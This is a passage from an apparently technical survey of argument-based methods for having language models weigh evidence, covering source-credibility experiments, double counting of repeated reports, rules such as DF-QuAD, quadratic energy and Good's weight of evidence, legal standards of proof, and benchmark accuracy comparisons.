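Agreement with people is a doubtful standard, though. In one of the original experiments, people's ratings of an argument moved towards their own party's position when the researchers described the parties as polarised. A model that did not copy this shift would score lower. The crowd workers whose ratings Yang and colleagues used had judged whether they would recommend an argument for a speech, and a false statement can suit a speech well. Yang and colleagues say that such ratings do not establish how much an argument should change anyone's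 position. When they applied their formula to past human discussions, giving every argument the same strength predicted people's final opinions about as well as using the classifier's strengths.

The low correlations therefore don't prove that the models' scores are wrong, but they remove the main reason to read a score of 0.85 as a measurement of anything in particular. A better test would check how often arguments with a given score point to the right answer, which requires claims whose answers are known.

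### Which sources models follow

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study of what sways language models, examined the text of the evidence but not who wrote it. It paired contentious questions with web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models' answers depended heavily on how closely a page matched the question, and very little on features that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Matching a question is a much weaker test than relevance in the legal sense, which requires evidence to change the probability of a claim. A page headed "Drug X and kidney disease: what you need to know" closely matches a question about the drug and kidney disease, but may contain no such evidence.

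In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, with each table attributed to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. This ranking is a sensible default when a reader knows nothing else, but a government press office can be wrong about a drug that a named patient has taken.

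The source a model says is more credible does not reliably predict which source it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences for 15 pairs of source types in each of 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger, and in 38 it was significantly reversed. If a system asks a model to score a source's credibility, the score may therefore not match how much that source influences the model's answers.

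Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured this gap directly, with newer models. In their scenarios, two sources disagree. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it would go with. Then they swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

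Several models identified the better record almost every time, but the swap's effect on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. Qwen3.8-27B was right about the records in 99.5% of cases, yet on average the swap did not move its choices. GPT-6 Sol was right every time and changed its choice every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 recognised the better record about as well, but the swap moved their choices by only 33.0 and 6.3 percentage points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, but a model whose choices stay the same after the swap has not used information that it can report.

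Stating a general principle for weighing evidence helped some models. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources in the prompt raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and arranging the same facts as a ledger changed little. Adding the principle then raised the effect to 64.4 points. A related model, Qwen3.6-27B, ended at 65.0 points, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point throughout. For the two larger models, laying out the evidence was less effective than also saying how to use it. An argument-based system lays out the evidence and specifies how to use it, provided that it records how reliable the sources are.

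A source's good record does not guarantee that a particular report is correct, and models also respond to misleading signs of rigour. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) built workplace chats in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a sound method but then reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when a correct interval would be more than fifty times wider.

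When six models reviewed that claim on its own, they identified the specific flaw in at least 95% of cases, but they usually missed a subtler flaw in a marketing example. In the chats, impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones across all the scenarios. In some reasoning traces, models called the narrow interval suspicious but still went along with the source.

Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact checks to make. They concluded that prompting produces blanket scepticism, but their figures are more mixed. They measured reliance on the source from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched this one. For GPT-5.4, the checklist lowered reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 and on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54, so the model became more sceptical mainly of the impossible ones. Claude Sonnet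 4.5 became much more sceptical of both, and two open-weight models relied more on both.

These results give a designer some reason to have a model examine each argument alone before combining them in a graph. But the same reviews also criticised every valid claim, so a score that only counted objections would mark down good evidence too. The model therefore has to state what is wrong in a form that someone can check.

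### Recognising evidence with a shared origin

One of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios closely matches the newspaper report. Two people pass on either the same original record or separate records. This difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 58.7 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. Adding a second person who merely repeated the first record moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 5.7 points. These models could therefore largely discount repetition when told where each report came from. The ability is fragile, since the independence of the records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points in another arrangement of the same kind of evidence.

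Schuster and colleagues found much less resistance. Showing a social media user's table twice made all 13 models favour it over a government agency's. When a single table was attributed to two social media users, the models mostly still favoured the agency's, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of people named as its source. An instruction to disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it. The two experiments differ in both models and format, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast reflects progress.

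The way a program splits its documents into records has a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only the number of records they were divided into. Splitting text from one source into several records raised the share of probability that four small models gave to its side by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. A setting that an engineer chose for convenience, such as passage length, can therefore change how much weight a model gives to a source.

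Liu and colleagues define independence relative to a claim. Suppose the newspaper report also includes an interview with a kidney specialist about the specialist's own patients. The report still adds no evidence beyond the trial about whether the drug works, but the interview is new evidence about whether the drug harms the kidneys. A program has to separate the parts of such a report by where they came from before it can count either one properly.

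ARGORA and Belief Engine are both designed to catch repetition by comparing wording. A program turns each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and if two lists are too similar, the system drops or sets aside one of the arguments. With this filter, repeating equivalent evidence three or five times did not change the simulated debater's position in Yang and colleagues' test. But the comparison doesn't test whether arguments share an origin. A headline such as "New hope for patients" might pass the filter although it rests entirely on the trial, while reports of two separate trials, in Norway and in Japan, might count as duplicates because they found the same thing.

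No filter can always tell from the text alone which reports share an origin. Liu and colleagues prove that a program can always group reports by origin only if identical texts always have the same origin. But two articles that each say "a trial found that patients on drug X did better" may describe one trial or two, so the system needs a record of origin from outside the text. For clinical trials, a registry number can serve as that record, because two reports with the same number describe the same trial, however differently they word the result.

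## Weighing the arguments to reach a verdict

Researchers have proposed many weighing rules for turning a scored graph into a verdict. Some accept or reject arguments without using numbers, some calculate a graded strength for each argument, and others apply the laws of probability. The choice matters in the drug X case, because under several of these rules a newspaper report that only repeats the trial's findings can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

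### Acceptance without numbers

The grounded rule, the most cautious of Dung's rules, needs only a list of which arguments attack which. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that a set S defends, where S defends an argument if S attacks all of that argument's attackers. The rule starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops changing.

Take three arguments about drug X:

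- T: the trial went well, so the doctor should prescribe the drug.
- K: the patient has kidney disease, so the doctor should not prescribe it.
- L: a lower dose would prevent the drug from building up.

T and K attack each other because they recommend opposite actions, and L attacks K. The graph has the same shape as the quarrel between the two warring countries in Dung's paper. The calculation takes three steps:

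1. F(∅) = {L}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers, and L is the only one.
2. F({L}) = {L, T}. The only attacker of T is K, and L attacks K.
3. F({L, T}) = {L, T}. K stays out because nothing attacks L. The set has stopped changing, so this is the result.

Without L, the rule accepts nothing, because T and K each have an attacker that no accepted argument attacks. Dung's example of such a deadlock is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. A sceptical reasoner draws neither conclusion. Adding the newspaper report as another argument for prescribing drug X doesn't break the deadlock, because the report and K also attack each other, and adding ten independent trials wouldn't break it either.

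The rule also ignores how good L is, so L removes K completely even if L is only a guess. Qlt-Arg, the method of Han and colleagues, uses credibility scores to set the direction of each attack, so a kidney argument scored 0.61 would eliminate a trial scored 0.60 as completely as a trial scored 0.20. If the two scores are equal, Qlt-Arg adds no attack between them, and the grounded rule accepts both items although they contradict each other.

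### Graded strength

Graded rules let a strong argument count for more than a weak one without eliminating it. The main experiments of Freedman and colleagues used DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the arguments on each side. If the arguments on one side have strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

V = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

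A side with no arguments has a combined strength of 0. Let b be the claim's base score, V₊ the combined strength of its supporters and V₋ that of its attackers. The claim's final strength is

b + (1 − b)(V₊ − V₋) if the supporters are stronger,

b − b(V₋ − V₊) if the attackers are stronger,

and b if the two sides are equal. The stronger side moves the claim part of the way towards 1 or 0, and its lead over the other side determines how far.

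Suppose the claim that drug X will do this patient more good than harm starts at 0.5, the trial supports it with a strength of 0.6, and the kidney disease attacks it with a strength of 0.7. The attack is stronger than the support by 0.1, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the system rejects the claim.

Now suppose the system counts the newspaper report as a second supporter, also at 0.6. The supporters' combined strength becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is 0.14 more than the strength of the opposing side. This raises the claim to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57, and the system accepts it, although the doctor has learned nothing new about the drug. The formula for V is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events will happen, but a trial and a report of the same trial are not independent.

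Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed DF-QuAD to avoid the sudden jumps in strength that an older rule allowed. Under that rule, a claim with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could raise it to a fairly high value.

A design problem about who should control the ventilation in a building illustrates the older rule, and DF-QuAD gives the same figures for it. Every base score is 0.5. Two arguments support automatic control: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. The second argument has three attackers, including the argument that the building is meant for young professionals. Their combined strength is 0.875, which reduces the second argument's score from 0.5 to about 0.06. Automatic control still reaches 0.77, almost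 entirely because of the energy argument. User control has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5. The designer can then choose the option with the higher score without a threshold.

A claim's base score can matter more than the arguments. In Freedman and colleagues' illustration about Kepler's works, the supporting argument leads by only 0.15, which would raise a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.575. To reach the reported 0.75, the claim has to start at about 0.71 (0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75). If the illustration follows this rule, the claim was already above the threshold, and the arguments added only 0.04. A claim that starts at 0.9 falls below 0.5 only if the attacking arguments lead by more than 0.44. When a system takes the base score from a language model's estimate, the graph may do little more than adjust an answer the model had already given.

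The quadratic energy rule subtracts instead of multiplying. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, compares it to three forces. Supporters push a claim's strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and a kind of gravity pulls it back to its base score. The energy E is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths. The claim then moves towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative, by the fraction

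E² / (1 + E²)

of the available distance. For drug X, E is −0.1 and the claim ends at 0.495, because squaring makes a small lead almost negligible. With the newspaper report, E is 0.5 and the claim rises to 0.60, so the repetition changes the verdict under this rule as well.

The idea of forces that settle into balance can also be applied to graphs in which arguments support or attack each other in circles, such as those ArgRAG builds from retrieved passages. Potyka reports no proof that the arguments' strengths always settle in such graphs, but no counterexample had been found by 2018, and the strengths usually settled in large random graphs.

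Graded rules can score the same claim differently, even on a small graph. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim about AI and employment with a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, quadratic energy gives 0.37, and a rule built on the exponential function gives 0.41. All three results are below 0.5, but with the cut-offs of one third and two thirds in Freedman and colleagues' 2026 system, DF-QuAD's result would mean "false" and the other two "uncertain".

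### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, expressed the laws of probability in a form that resembles a pair of scales. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight that evidence E gives to a claim C as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

W(C : E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Evidence for the claim has a positive weight, evidence against it has a negative weight, and irrelevant evidence has a weight of 0. Adding the weight of the evidence to the logarithm of the odds before it gives the logarithm of the odds after it, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Turing measured weights in decibans, using ten times the base-10 logarithm. Good thought one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight people can perceive.

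Suppose we start with even odds that drug X will do this patient more good than harm. The trial is somewhat better than the one in the earlier calculation, and its result is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Kidney disease like this patient's is a quarter as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1 × 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.43. In decibans, the trial counts about 4.8 in favour of the claim and the kidney disease about 6.0 against it.

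If the doctor multiplies by 3 again for the newspaper report, the odds become 2.25 and the probability 0.69. Probability theory is therefore no protection against double counting when someone enters the wrong ratio. But it does specify the right one. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives the general formula for two pieces of evidence:

W(C : E₁ and E₂) = W(C : E₁) + W(C : E₂ given E₁)

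The last term is the weight of the second piece for someone who already knows the first. For a doctor who has already counted the trial, the newspaper report has a ratio of 1 and therefore a weight of 0, and the probability stays at 0.43. Good applies the same reasoning to juries. A juror who takes the accused being on trial as a sign of guilt counts the same evidence twice, because the reasons for the charge overlap with the evidence the jury is about to hear.

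Good acknowledged that most weights of evidence in a trial are very imprecise, and proposed treating each as a bell curve instead of a single number. Suppose the doctor's two weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 decibans. The total is then about −1.2 decibans with a standard deviation of 4.2, so the range within one standard deviation corresponds to probabilities from 0.22 to 0.67. That range includes 0.5, so the doctor's estimates are too rough to settle the question. DF-QuAD's final strength of 0.45 is a single number and doesn't show this uncertainty.

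### Repeated reasons and reasons that interact

The table shows how the newspaper report affects the result under each rule. The last row uses likelihood ratios and the graded rules use scores, so only this effect can be compared across rows.

| Rule | Trial and kidney disease | Report counted as new support |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded rule | Accepts neither argument | Accepts none of the three |
| DF-QuAD | 0.45 | 0.57 |
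| Quadratic energy | 0.495 | 0.60 |
| Probability | 0.43 | 0.69 |

DF-QuAD gives the claim the same strength even if we try to fix this by letting the report support only the argument about the trial. The report raises that argument's strength from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the claim again ends at 0.57. The two calculations always agree because x + (1 − x)y equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

The repair fails because the trial's single score covers both whether the trial took place and how strongly it would count. The report is evidence only that the trial took place, but it raises the whole score. Han and colleagues use a variant of DF-QuAD that scores each arrow separately from the argument it starts from, then multiplies the two scores. Suppose the trial argument is almost certainly true, with a score of 0.95, and its arrow to the claim has a weight of 0.63. Their product is about 0.6,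 the same as before. The report can now raise only the argument's score, from 0.95 to 0.98. The claim's final score is 0.46, and the system still rejects it.

In other cases, reasons should add up. Verheij, in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, imagines a judge who would not punish John, a first offender, for only robbing someone or only injuring someone, but might punish him for both. DF-QuAD reproduces this judgement with the drug X numbers. The claim that the judge should punish John starts at 0.5, the first offence attacks it with 0.7, and each crime supports it with 0.6. The claim ends at 0.45 with one crime and 0.57 with two. This arithmetic is reasonable here but was wrong for the newspaper report, and nothing in the scores distinguishes the two cases.

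Reasons can also weaken each other. In *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, Prakken gives the example of a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home. Together they may be less unpleasant than either alone, and for some runners the combination is a reason to go out. Similarly, two witnesses who tell the same story can be less convincing than one if they belong to a group whose members confirm each other's false statements more often than true ones. Prakken concludes that, in general, the strengths of individual reasons don't determine the strength of their combination.

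DF-QuAD and quadratic energy attempt that calculation, but under both rules adding a supporter can never lower a claim's score. Probability can represent a second witness whose agreement makes the story less likely. Suppose the odds start even and the first witness's statement is three times as probable if the story is true as if it is false. The story is then 75% probable. Suppose also that, given the first statement, the second witness would repeat it with a probability of 0.6 if the story is true and 0.9 if it is false. That ratio of 2/3 lowers the story's probability to 67%. Someone has to supply those two figures, though. A probabilistic network, which is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, needs a figure for every combination of the reasons that bear directly on a claim. Ten yes-or-no reasons require 1,024 figures.

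Prakken also requires that a flawed reason not count at all. If one witness turns out to be unreliable, the court should set that witness's statement aside and weigh what remains. DF-QuAD can do this, because an unopposed attacker with a strength of 1 reduces its target to 0. This is the right result when the target is an argument that cites an invented trial and the attack is that no such trial exists, though Alfano and colleagues consider it a defect that the target's base score then makes no difference. Under quadratic energy, a single attacker can remove at most half of its target's strength, so an argument that cites an invented trial and has a base score of 0.9 would keep a strength of at least 0.45.

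Alfano and colleagues' criticism of quadratic energy also depends on what the arguments represent. In their example, a claim has a base score of 1, and two attackers of full strength reduce it to 0.2. Adding five supporters and five more attackers, all of full strength, leaves the score at 0.2, although the sides are now nearly even. They find this unsatisfactory and propose dividing by the total strength on both sides, which in one version raises the score to 0.9. But if the arguments are independent pieces of evidence with equal weights, Good's addition also cancels the five added pairs and leaves the effect of the other two attackers unchanged. Their proposal makes more sense if the arguments are opinions in a debate and the score should reflect how divided the participants are.

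### What the numbers mean

A base score of 0.6 has no agreed meaning, whereas a likelihood ratio of 3 has a definite one that someone with enough data could check. For experts' opinions, Potyka suggests that the base score mean the share of an expert's past assessments that were correct, adjusted so that an expert with no record gets 0.5. But the quadratic energy rule doesn't treat the score that way. If an expert with a score of 0.5 supports a claim that starts at 0.5, the rule raises the claim to 0.60, although a source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions gives no information. Support from an expert who is right only 30% of the time still raises the claim to 0.54, when the claim should fall below 0.5. DF-QuAD raises the claim to 0.75 and 0.65 in the same two cases.

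The Bayesian objection to graded rules starts from Good's argument that the weight of evidence can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. Good also assumes that the final probability depends only on this weight and the initial probability. The weight must then be a function of the ratio of those two probabilities of the evidence, called the likelihood ratio, and requiring weights to add up makes it the logarithm of that ratio. If base scores are meant to measure evidence, a rule that combines them differently violates one of these assumptions, and its designer should be able to identify which one.

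One graded rule that Alfano and colleagues examine is close to Good's. It adds the strengths of the supporting arguments to the claim's initial log-odds and subtracts the strengths of the attacking ones. But no strength can exceed 1, so with natural logarithms a single argument can multiply the odds by at most about 2.7, which is less than the trial's ratio of 3.

Using probability also requires people to state what they are taking as given. Good discusses the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's argument that courts should exclude evidence that a murdered woman's husband had battered her, because few batterers murder their wives. That argument leaves out that someone did murder her. When Good included this fact, Dershowitz's own statistics gave odds of about 10 to 1 that a husband who battered his wife about once a year was guilty, before any other evidence. An argument graph might give "few batterers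 murder their wives" a high score because it is true, without showing anywhere that the wife in this case was murdered.

Defenders of graded rules can reply that many reasons aren't evidence in Good's sense. "Automatic control saves energy" is a reason to choose automatic control, but it makes little sense to ask how probable the saving would be if automatic control were the right choice. Good's weights leave out values by design, and Good says that a decision needs values too. And a language model that cannot score arguments reliably may be no better at estimating the two conditional probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Prakken similarly defends rough methods for people who reason with limited time and coarse approximations, but allows that precise knowledge may justify a more sophisticated model.

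The main argument for graded rules is that they are practical. Unlike the grounded rule, they can reach a verdict when two arguments attack each other, and they can show when the verdict was close. They need only one number per argument, and a program can evaluate a graph without loops in a single pass. Potyka points out that influence runs only in the direction of the arrows, whereas in probability it usually runs both ways. If the doctor learned from other patients that drug X works well, a probabilistic model would also raise the probability that an unverified report of a successful trial was true. An argument graph changes that report's strength only if someone draws an arrow to it, which makes a result easier to trace.

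A Bayesian would reply that much of this simplicity comes from ignoring how reasons interact. Anyone willing to ignore that can use Good's addition, which also needs only one number for each piece of evidence. It is also easy to inspect, because it looks like Franklin's two columns with a weight beside each entry. When pieces of evidence depend on each other, however, their weights depend on the order in which they are considered. If the doctor reads an accurate newspaper report of the trial before the trial itself, the report gets most of the weight and the trial gets little, although the total is the same. DF-QuAD has a similar problem, because a supporter with strength 0.6 adds 0.6 to an empty side but only 0.24 to a side that already has another supporter of that strength. The grounded rule is the easiest to explain in words, because each argument it accepts either has no attackers or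 is defended by accepted arguments that attack them.

The probabilistic method is better for factual claims whose evidence comes with usable frequencies, because errors in its numbers can be discovered. A graded rule is a reasonable way to keep track of the arguments when a choice depends on values, but its result is not a probability. Freedman and colleagues avoid the question of what scores mean by judging them on whether they lead to correct verdicts, so the case for their rule is experimental.

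### Thresholds and standards of proof

A final strength becomes a verdict only when someone chooses a threshold. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 in 2024 because it suited the task and was easy to test, and did not tune it. A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable when both kinds of error are equally bad. If they are not, and the strength is a probability, decision theory says to accept the claim when its probability exceeds

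cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If giving drug X to a patient it harms is three times as bad as withholding it from one it would help, the threshold for giving it is a 0.75 probability that it will help. The same threshold would mean much less for a strength calculated with DF-QuAD, because a single unopposed supporter with a score of 0.5 raises a claim from a neutral 0.5 to 0.75.

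Courts also set a higher standard of proof when the stakes are higher. In common-law countries, a civil case usually requires a preponderance of the evidence (the claim is more likely true than not), while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Carneades, a computational model of legal argument, lets a user set a separate standard of proof for each statement in a graph. A version with numerical weights defines four standards. The last column of the table assumes that a lower dose has reduced the kidney argument to 0.3 while the trial stays at 0.6. The cut-offs are invented for the example.

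| Standard | What it requires | Drug X at a lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the claim | Met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The strongest argument for the claim outweighs the strongest against it | Met, 0.6 to 0.3 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | In addition, the strongest argument for it is above a minimum (here 0.5) and leads by a margin (here 0.2) | Met |
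| Beyond reasonable doubt | In addition, the strongest argument against it is below a ceiling (here 0.2) | Not met |

Under the last three standards, Carneades compares only the strongest argument on each side. At the original dose, the kidney disease counts for 0.7, so the newspaper report cannot change the verdict, because two supporting arguments at 0.6 are no stronger than one. Likewise, John's two crimes count for no more than one unless someone enters them as a single, stronger argument.

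Carneades also specifies how to treat a premise that nobody has argued about, which the other rules leave to whoever builds the graph. It divides premises into three types. An ordinary premise needs support from the person who relies on it. An assumption holds until someone questions it. An exception counts as absent until the other side produces evidence for it. Lawyers call the duty to produce such evidence the burden of production, and distinguish it from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the court once the evidence has been presented.

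Suppose nobody has tested the patient's kidneys. If the argument from the trial lists kidney disease as an exception, the argument stands, and the system may recommend drug X. If the argument instead lists healthy kidneys as an ordinary premise, it fails until someone does the test. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of premise type determines whether the system can recommend the drug without a kidney test.

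## Whether the procedure decides as well as the model alone

Given the same trial and the same kidney disease, a system can accept or reject drug X depending on its weighing rule, its threshold and how it classifies one premise. Researchers can't tell from the arithmetic which set-up decides well, so they run a system on claims with known answers and count how often it is right.

### What to compare

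A fair test of an argument graph keeps the language model and the evidence fixed and changes only how the model reaches its verdict. It should compare the graph with the same model answering "true" or "false" directly. It should also include the model answering after a reasoning trace, since a graph might help only by letting the model write more before it answers. Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts, should be included because repeated calls can improve answers without any arguments.

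The procedure and the model alone have to be given the same evidence, because a system that reads the drug X trial report should beat a model that hasn't seen it, whatever the system does with the report. The number of claims also matters. With 500, a method with a true accuracy of 80% can easily score 3 points higher or lower by luck, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better.

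### The first experiments

Freedman and colleagues tested their 2024 system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets came from common misconceptions, questions that require several facts, and medical board exams. In one version of the system, every claim started with a neutral score of 0.5, and in another, the model set the starting score. They compared the system with direct answers, reasoning traces and a bare confidence score from the model, but not with majority voting.

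GPT-4o, the largest model in the study, judged only the medical claims. It was right 85% of the time, whether it answered directly or with a reasoning trace. With one argument on each side, the system was right 83% of the time when GPT-4o set the claim's starting score and 74% when the claim started with a neutral score. With a second layer of arguments, these figures were 80% and 76%.

Seven smaller models judged all three sets. They averaged 68% with reasoning traces, 66% with direct answers, 66% with the system using self-scored claims and 60% with the system using neutral claims. Freedman and colleagues' conclusion that the system performs comparably to chain of thought therefore fits only the self-scored version. That version averaged 66.0%, barely above the 65.7% for the confidence score alone. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that the arguments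 added little to the model's own score for the claim. There were exceptions, such as Mixtral, which rose from 77% to 81% on the misconceptions.

### Stronger judges and panels of experts

In *ART* ("adaptive reasoning trees"), Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the scores by having arguments compete. One model writes the arguments, and a judge model compares every supporting argument with every attacking one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the wins and losses into strengths, which the system averages with the scores the judge gives each argument on its own. DF-QuAD then computes the verdict. The table gives the accuracy of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using one argument on each side.

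| Method | Medical claims | Claims needing several facts | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, direct | 54.5% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 8B model, reasoning trace | 64.6% | 73.6% | 70.4% |
| 8B model, ART with itself as judge | 56.0% | 59.2% | 68.2% |
| 8B model, ART with the 70B model as judge | 63.6% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| 70B model, direct | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| 70B model, reasoning trace | 74.3% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
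| 70B model, ART with itself as judge | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |

With the large judge, ART beats the small model's direct answers by 9 to 13 points, but anyone who can run the large model would do better still by asking it directly. When the same model is used throughout, a reasoning trace beats ART in all six comparisons. The competition improved on the 2024 system, whose accuracy with the 70B model was 67.7%, 68.4% and 68.4%. For the large model, more arguments on each side made little difference, and a second layer reduced accuracy, to 63.0% on the misconceptions.

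With one argument on each side, the judge makes only one comparison. Unless it declares a tie, the formula gives the winning argument a strength of 1 and the losing argument 0. In a version that uses only these strengths, DF-QuAD then sets the claim's strength to 1 or 0, so the verdict is the judge's choice of the better argument. The large model scored 68.8%, 74.2% and 80.6% this way, much as it did with the averaged scores. A judge may well prefer the argument for the answer it would have given directly, and a reader can't tell from the graph whether it did.

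Jin and colleagues obtained better results with ARGORA, their panel of model experts. Three GPT-4o-mini experts answered seven sets of multiple-choice questions, and ARGORA used a graph for each proposed answer to choose the winner. On questions about misconceptions the panel scored 88.2%, compared with 82.6% for the best alternative. It beat the best alternative by up to 3.2 points on three other sets, tied on one, and scored slightly below majority voting on medical and graduate-level science questions. The comparison with voting was uneven, because the vote used only three samples, drawn at a setting that produces little variation, while the panel needed many more model calls. A comparison within ARGORA avoids this problem. When the experts disagreed, weighing the arguments turned wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse on six of the seven sets.

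### Predicting who won a debate

In November 2026, Han and colleagues published a broader comparison that covered 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of six kinds of debate. The questions included whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, whether a reply on an online forum changed the original poster's mind, and what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. Every method started from the same transcript. The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its thinking mode off.

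Their own method for debates, Qnt-Arg, writes arguments from the standpoint of each speaker in the transcript. It scores each argument's validity separately from its relevance to its target. The claim's base score comes from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. DF-QuAD then combines these scores. The argument methods in the table use two layers of arguments.

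| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' 2024 system, neutral start | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek, direct | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning trace | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek, majority vote of five | 76.4% |
| Decision model, direct | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral start | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral start and one score per argument | 72.4% |

The 2024 system did badly here, though this was only its neutral version. It also prompts a model for any argument for and against the claim, whereas the outcome of a debate depends on what the speakers said. The last row of the table is the closest match to this system, and the gap of almost 8 points suggests that building the graph from the speakers' own positions helped a great deal.

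Qnt-Arg starts from the decision model's answer, so the most important comparison is with the decision model alone. Qnt-Arg scored 1.4 points higher, a difference of 31 cases, 22 of them from the Supreme Court. On Supreme Court cases overall, DeepSeek's majority vote did better than both, scoring 83.6% to Qnt-Arg's 81.0%.

The gain also depended on the decision model's initial confidence. When it gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, weighing the arguments corrected 25 errors and added 33. Based on the published percentages, this group contained about 1,270 cases, and in the other 900 or so, Qnt-Arg corrected 39 more errors than it added. A designer could use the arguments only in doubtful cases, but this would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points compared with using them in every case.

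In Han and colleagues' test, a fixed formula, DF-QuAD, used the arguments better than a language model did. DF-QuAD reached 78.4% accuracy from the graph, all its scores and the decision model's starting probability. DeepSeek reached 75.1% when it was given the same material and made the decision itself.

### Weighing retrieved passages

ArgRAG, which builds its graph from retrieved passages, outperformed the model alone in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. Using GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages per claim, it correctly judged 89.8% of public-health claims and 80.4% of political ones. The model scored 83.8% and 72.5% without passages, and 67.0% and 71.6% when it read them before answering. Plain retrieval was a weak baseline in these tests, because the passages made the model less accurate.

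Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek on three other collections of claims. The table gives the results with ten passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek reading the passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
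| Qlt-Arg only where passages are rejected | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Decision model reading the passages | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |

ArgRAG did worse than plain retrieval on all three, and worse than using no passages at all. Its equal base scores may partly explain this, but replacing them with a model's estimates raised its accuracy by at most 3.5 points. These tests used a newer model and different claims from the original tests, so it's unclear which change reversed the result. However, the newer model was much less easily misled by what it read.

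Qlt-Arg leaves the final decision to the language model, but gives it each passage's credibility score and marks the passages that the grounded rule accepts. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article beneath it gave violent vomiting as the cause. DeepSeek answered yes when given only the passages. A decision model gave the article's text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and the rule rejected the headline. DeepSeek correctly answered no when it was also given the scores and marks.

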